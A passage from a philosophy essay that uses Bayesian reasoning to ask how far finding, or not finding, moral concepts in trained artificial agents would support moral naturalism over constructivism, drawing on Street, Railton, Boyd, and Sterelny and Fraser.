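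A constructivist can still expect agents to converge, because agents with similar aims and problems will often build similar solutions independently. A commenter on the essay *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* rejects moral realism but expects any species with sexual reproduction and harmful recessive genes to develop a taboo against incest. The essay points out that a realist and an antirealist could both predict that all humans would agree after enough reflection. They would differ only over whether people had discovered a truth.

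Street's version would only partly apply to the agents in the test. She thinks a chimpanzee without any language may experience a favour as calling for one in return. But she reserves full evaluative judgment for creatures that can step back from such tendencies and question them. Small networks could have at most a simple version of what she attributes to the chimpanzee.

### How far a positive result should move us

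Bayes' rule gives the right size of the change in belief. Suppose naturalism (N) and a constructivist rival (C) are the only options, and each starts with a probability of 0.5. Suppose also that convergence (E) has a probability of 0.8 if naturalism is true and 0.7 if the rival is true. After researchers observe convergence,

P(N | E) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.75 ≈ 0.53.

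These numbers are only illustrative, but any two views that both expect convergence will give a similar result. The result depends on the ratio of 0.8 to 0.7, or about 1.14. Reaching a probability of 0.9 would take 17 independent results with this ratio. Rerunning one experiment with new random weights would not produce independent results, because whatever explained the first convergence would also explain the reruns.

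With the same numbers, the probability of a failure to converge would be 0.2 if naturalism is true and 0.3 if the rival view is true. A failure would lower the probability of naturalism from 0.5 to 0.4, a larger change than a success would produce.

Only a result that shared incentives can't easily explain would have a larger likelihood ratio. The best candidate is concern for the powerless that brings no reward. Suppose agents in many different worlds kept sparing neighbours that could never retaliate, even though they lost points by doing so, nobody was watching and training continued for a long time. Training on ordinary reward should have removed that behaviour. If the result has a probability of 0.2 under some form of moral realism and 0.02 under the constructivist rival, observing it would raise the probability of the realist view from 0.5 to 0.91.

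The figure of 0.02 assumes that researchers have ruled out more mundane explanations, such as agents being unable to tell who is powerless. If such an accident were likely enough to raise that figure to 0.1, the probability of the realist view would rise only to 0.67. Finding a variable for the powerless neighbour's losses would be weaker evidence than finding that agents act on it to their own disadvantage, because the variable might only help them predict what the neighbour does next.

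It is also unclear whether this result would help the naturalists discussed above. The feedback Railton describes comes from groups that can resist, and the norms Sterelny and Fraser describe last because they benefit those who follow them. The result would mainly support the bolder view that any sufficiently capable social learner will discover moral facts and care about them.

### How far a failure should move us

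Finding no moral variables would count most against the bolder view, that any capable social learner encounters moral facts. Suppose a thorough search has a 0.1 probability of finding none if that view is true and a 0.5 probability if it is false. Finding none would then lower the view's probability from 0.5 to 0.17. This assumes that the agents were capable enough for the view to apply to them and that the same methods did find an inequality variable in agents rewarded for equality.

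If moral facts depend on human needs, by contrast, finding nothing in a simulated orchard may be equally likely whether the view is true or false, in which case its probability stays at 0.5. Railton says that the value he describes is human value and exists only because humans do. A philosopher who thinks morality concerns only beings that can feel could respond in the same way, because a world without such beings contains no moral facts for agents to find.

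A naturalist who dismisses a negative result because the agents were nothing like humans can't then treat a positive result from the same agents as confirmation. If the agents are equally likely to fail to form moral concepts whether or not naturalism is true, they are also equally likely to succeed, since the probabilities of failure and success add up to 1.

The table shows what four possible results would mean under each of five views. "Other-regarding" variables represent what happens to others even when it doesn't affect the agent's own reward.

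| View | No such variables | Prudential variables only | Variables that differ by environment | The same other-regarding variables everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any capable social learner meets moral facts | Strong evidence against | Evidence against | Evidence against | Strong evidence for |
| Boyd | Little bearing, since the agents lack human needs | Little bearing | Expected if the agents' needs differ | Some support if the agents have a shared cluster of needs |
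| Railton | Little bearing, since the feedback can work without concepts | Expected where victims can't push back | Expected where groups differ in power | More than the theory predicts |
| Sterelny and Fraser | Evidence against, if cooperation paid | Compatible, since morality is a version of prudence | Expected, since the best norms differ | Support if the variables follow what sustains cooperation |
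| Street and other constructivists | Compatible | Expected | Expected | Explained by shared problems, unless the agents act on them at a cost |

If the variables differ by environment, the constructivists will have predicted much the same thing as Sterelny and Fraser. They would still disagree about whether the facts the variables track are moral facts, and more training runs wouldn't settle that.

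### Harm without anyone to suffer it

Reciprocity is a pattern of behaviour, so it can exist among agents that feel nothing, but it is less clear that harm can. Destroying an agent's apples lowers its score, but if things can't go badly *for* the agent, its neighbours may have no harm to represent.

Street's analysis of pain distinguishes a sensation from an unreflective push to avoid or stop it. After certain drugs or operations, patients sometimes report that they feel the same sensation but no longer mind it. A trained agent has something like the push, because it avoids whatever lowers its reward. But there is no good reason to think that a small network in a simulated orchard also has the sensation, and without it the agent has no pain in Street's sense.

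Finding no harm variable in agents trained without human language would be weak evidence about whether harm is a natural concept. If we did find a variable for a neighbour's lost points, we would still have to explain why losing points should count as harm.

One answer would extend Railton's idea of interests, which he applies only to people, to artificial agents. Facts about an agent and its situation would determine its interests, and harm would be a setback to those interests, whether or not the agent felt anything. Researchers could look for a representation of harm in this sense by comparing two attacks that take the same number of points from a neighbour, one of which also slows it for the next 100 steps. A variable that responded more strongly to the attack that slows the neighbour would represent damage to its prospects and not just a change in its score. This would be a real step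 towards a concept of harm, but if harm requires suffering, the agents would still not have encountered any.

Giving the agents the capacity to suffer would improve the test, but it would mean harming them. A safer alternative is to train a network, without any human language, to predict recordings of real animals. An injured animal limps, guards its wound, eats less and avoids the place where it was hurt. A single variable for something like pain would connect these behaviors, so it would help even a network that had never felt anything to predict them. Researchers could then check whether the variable also worked for a species not in the recordings.
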